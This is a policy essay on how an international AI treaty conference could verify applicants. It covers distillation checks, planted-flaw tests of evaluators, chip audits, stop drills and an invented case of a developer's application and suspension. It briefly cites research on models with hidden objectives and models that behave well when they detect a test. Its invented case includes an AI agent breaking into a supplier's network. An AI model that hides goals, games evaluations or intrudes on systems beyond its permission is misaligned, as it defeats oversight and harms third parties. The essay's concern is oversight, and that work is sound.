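Training records make it easier to spot distillation, in which a developer trains its model to copy another. The records would probably show a smaller training run than the model's score suggests, or a large amount of text from another company's model. Baker and colleagues suggest asking a developer to trace a random sample of its training data to the source. Distillation need not disqualify an applicant, but delegates should know whether the applicant has managed a frontier training run or has learned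 to imitate the result.

### Testing the evaluators

An AI institute or a private evaluator has to show that it can find problems in a model. A panel could take eight models, plant a flaw in four of them and ask the applicant to identify those four. An applicant who guessed would have a 1 in 70 chance of succeeding. The test needs the four sound models because an applicant that called every model flawed would otherwise get a perfect score.

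*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a similar exercise. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only question the model and did not discover it. A panel should therefore give every applicant the same access, or it may mistake better access for greater skill.

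By supplying the models itself, the panel would also avoid a problem that Scher and Thiergart identify in evaluations between rival countries, where the evaluator must confirm that it has received the right model. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and if the panel reuses the same flaws, applicants will learn what to expect. At least one of the models should behave well whenever it detects a test, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

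The panel should also examine past work. It could choose one of the applicant's findings and ask another institute to repeat the evaluation from the written method alone. If the results differ, the applicant and the other institute should both explain why before the panel blames the applicant, because the developer may have changed the model since. For work on unreleased models, the panel would also need the developer's permission.

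Passing these tests would show that an evaluator is good at its work, but not that the models it has approved are safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The panel should state this limit on its certificate, in case a developer tries to use the certificate in advertising.

### Audits, drills and security reviews

Inspectors can watch an applicant carry out many treaty duties. Suppose a cloud company claims that its register gives the correct location of every chip. If 5 per cent of the locations were wrong, an inspector who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The inspector should choose the chips on arrival, so that no one has time to move them first.

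Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be running an unreported training job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. A cloud company that had already run this check on its own chips could show the panel the results.

A drill could test whether a developer can stop training on request. Inspectors would telephone without warning, name a training run and time the response. The developer would have to halt the run, save the logs and inform its government, while electricity readings confirmed that the chips had stopped work. If 10,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a three-hour stop would cost about $60,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. A government could take part in the same drill to show that its orders reach the right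 people. Staff may still perform better in a drill than in a real emergency, when the company could lose a product launch by stopping.

Security is harder to judge because a company may not know that someone has broken in. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A conference that required this level for entry at the time would have excluded every developer.

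States could ask each applicant for a recent security review by professional hackers, with proof that it had fixed the most serious weaknesses. The conference should choose the reviewers, because a company could hire lenient ones. Thieves could use the full report, so the reviewers should give delegates only the security level and the date of the review.

### Who should certify the result?

| Certifier | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best task |
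|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | Can demand records and punish lies | May favour its own companies, or want to keep one out | Confirming the figures a company has given its regulator |
| Panel of AI institutes | Has technical skill from several countries | May depend on developers for access to models | Judging the technical evidence |
| Private auditors | Are used to confidential business records | Usually depend on fees from the companies they check | Checking invoices, chip registers and security |
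| Treaty secretariat | Can apply the same procedure to everyone | Is likely to have few technical staff | Receiving applications and publishing decisions |

Relying on the home state to verify a company's claim would repeat the weakness of the 1982 seabed rules, which required an investor to have a participating government certify its spending. A conference should let companies apply directly and ask their governments only to confirm records. If a government refuses to reply, the panel could look for the same facts in invoices and interviews.

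Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of AI safety institutes oversee audits, while Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's system of regulation. Belfield's approach could work well once a treaty is in force and countries have regulators worth certifying, but too few have them now. A panel from the institutes would be more practical for the first conference.

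The panel could have seven members, none from the applicant's own country, and decide by five votes so that no single government could block an application. China and the United States would probably refuse to let each other's experts inspect their companies' secrets. Each applicant could therefore choose two examiners from a list that all the states had approved. The two would study the confidential material and report their measurements to the other members. Two dishonest examiners could mislead the panel, but the other members could check their report by questioning the engineers and looking at the invoices.

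Private auditors could do the routine work if the secretariat chose them and billed the applicant. A company then could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract. Fees should be lower for small institutes and charities, which might otherwise have to ask a developer to pay.

### An application from filing to suspension

Aldermere is an invented developer in the Netherlands. The conference in this example admits a developer as an observer if its model beats those in wide use for a year and the company has itself used at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model. That training run must have finished before 1 March 2027, when states agreed to negotiate. They chose this threshold because they are discussing a limit at that level.

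Aldermere applies on 3 May 2027. It says that it trained a model with 60 billion active parameters on 32 trillion tokens over 70 days, ending in January. The usual formula gives 6 × 60 billion × 32 trillion, or about 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company submits:

- invoices for 6,000 rented chips, which come to about 10.1 million chip-hours;
- its code, its data and a checkpoint for every hour of training, except for 252 hours that it lost when a storage system failed;
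- the names of five engineers who worked on the run;
- a list of its investors, government contracts and safety incidents.

Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the chips would have had to run at 32 per cent of full speed, which is believable. On 17 May the secretariat publishes a summary without the confidential material, and states have fourteen days to comment.

The panel works through June. Aldermere's model clearly beats the older models on new problems, and the engineers give consistent accounts of the storage failure. The two examiners apply the memorisation test to every hour with surviving checkpoints and repeat the training for a random 20 of those hours. All 20 repeats match. If 15 per cent of the hours were false, the repeats would have had a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The checks use about 250,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $500,000, at the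 $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for a common AI chip.

The missing hours make up 15 per cent of the run. Without them, the panel can confirm only 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2 per cent below the threshold. Baker and colleagues recommend asking for clarification before taking stronger action on an unclear finding, so the panel writes to Aldermere. The company sends the repair report, which shows why the checkpoints are missing but does not prove that training continued. On 16 July the panel rejects the application. It lets the engineers speak at two technical sessions as invited experts while the company appeals.

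Aldermere appeals on 30 July to three experts who did not sit on the panel. It now supplies the data centre's electricity readings, which show that all 6,000 chips were busy during the missing hours. Even at a fifth of full speed, they would have added 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to about 1.09 × 10²⁵. But the chips could have been doing other work while Aldermere inserted a checkpoint from a different run. Choi and colleagues call this a "glue-ing" attack and found that a sign of it is that the model has not memorised data from before the join.

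The appeal experts test the first checkpoint after the gap. They find traces of data from before the gap and of the data Aldermere says it used during the gap, and they admit the company on 27 August. The test is still new, so a small doubt remains, but a mistake would only give one more company a non-voting seat.

Every September the secretariat asks observers to update their lists of interests and incidents, but it does not ask whether their models are still among the best. Aldermere passes this review in September 2028.

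That November a former engineer reports that one of Aldermere's AI agents broke into a supplier's network in February, and that managers left the incident off the list. The supplier's logs confirm the report. Aldermere has 21 days to reply and admits the omission. On 12 December the conference votes by a two-thirds majority to suspend Aldermere for hiding the incident, which it could have disclosed without losing its seat. If Aldermere had faked its training records, the panel would have cancelled its admission.

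Aldermere files a full account on 15 January 2029. The panel checks it with the supplier, and the company returns on 5 February without having to prove its training record again.
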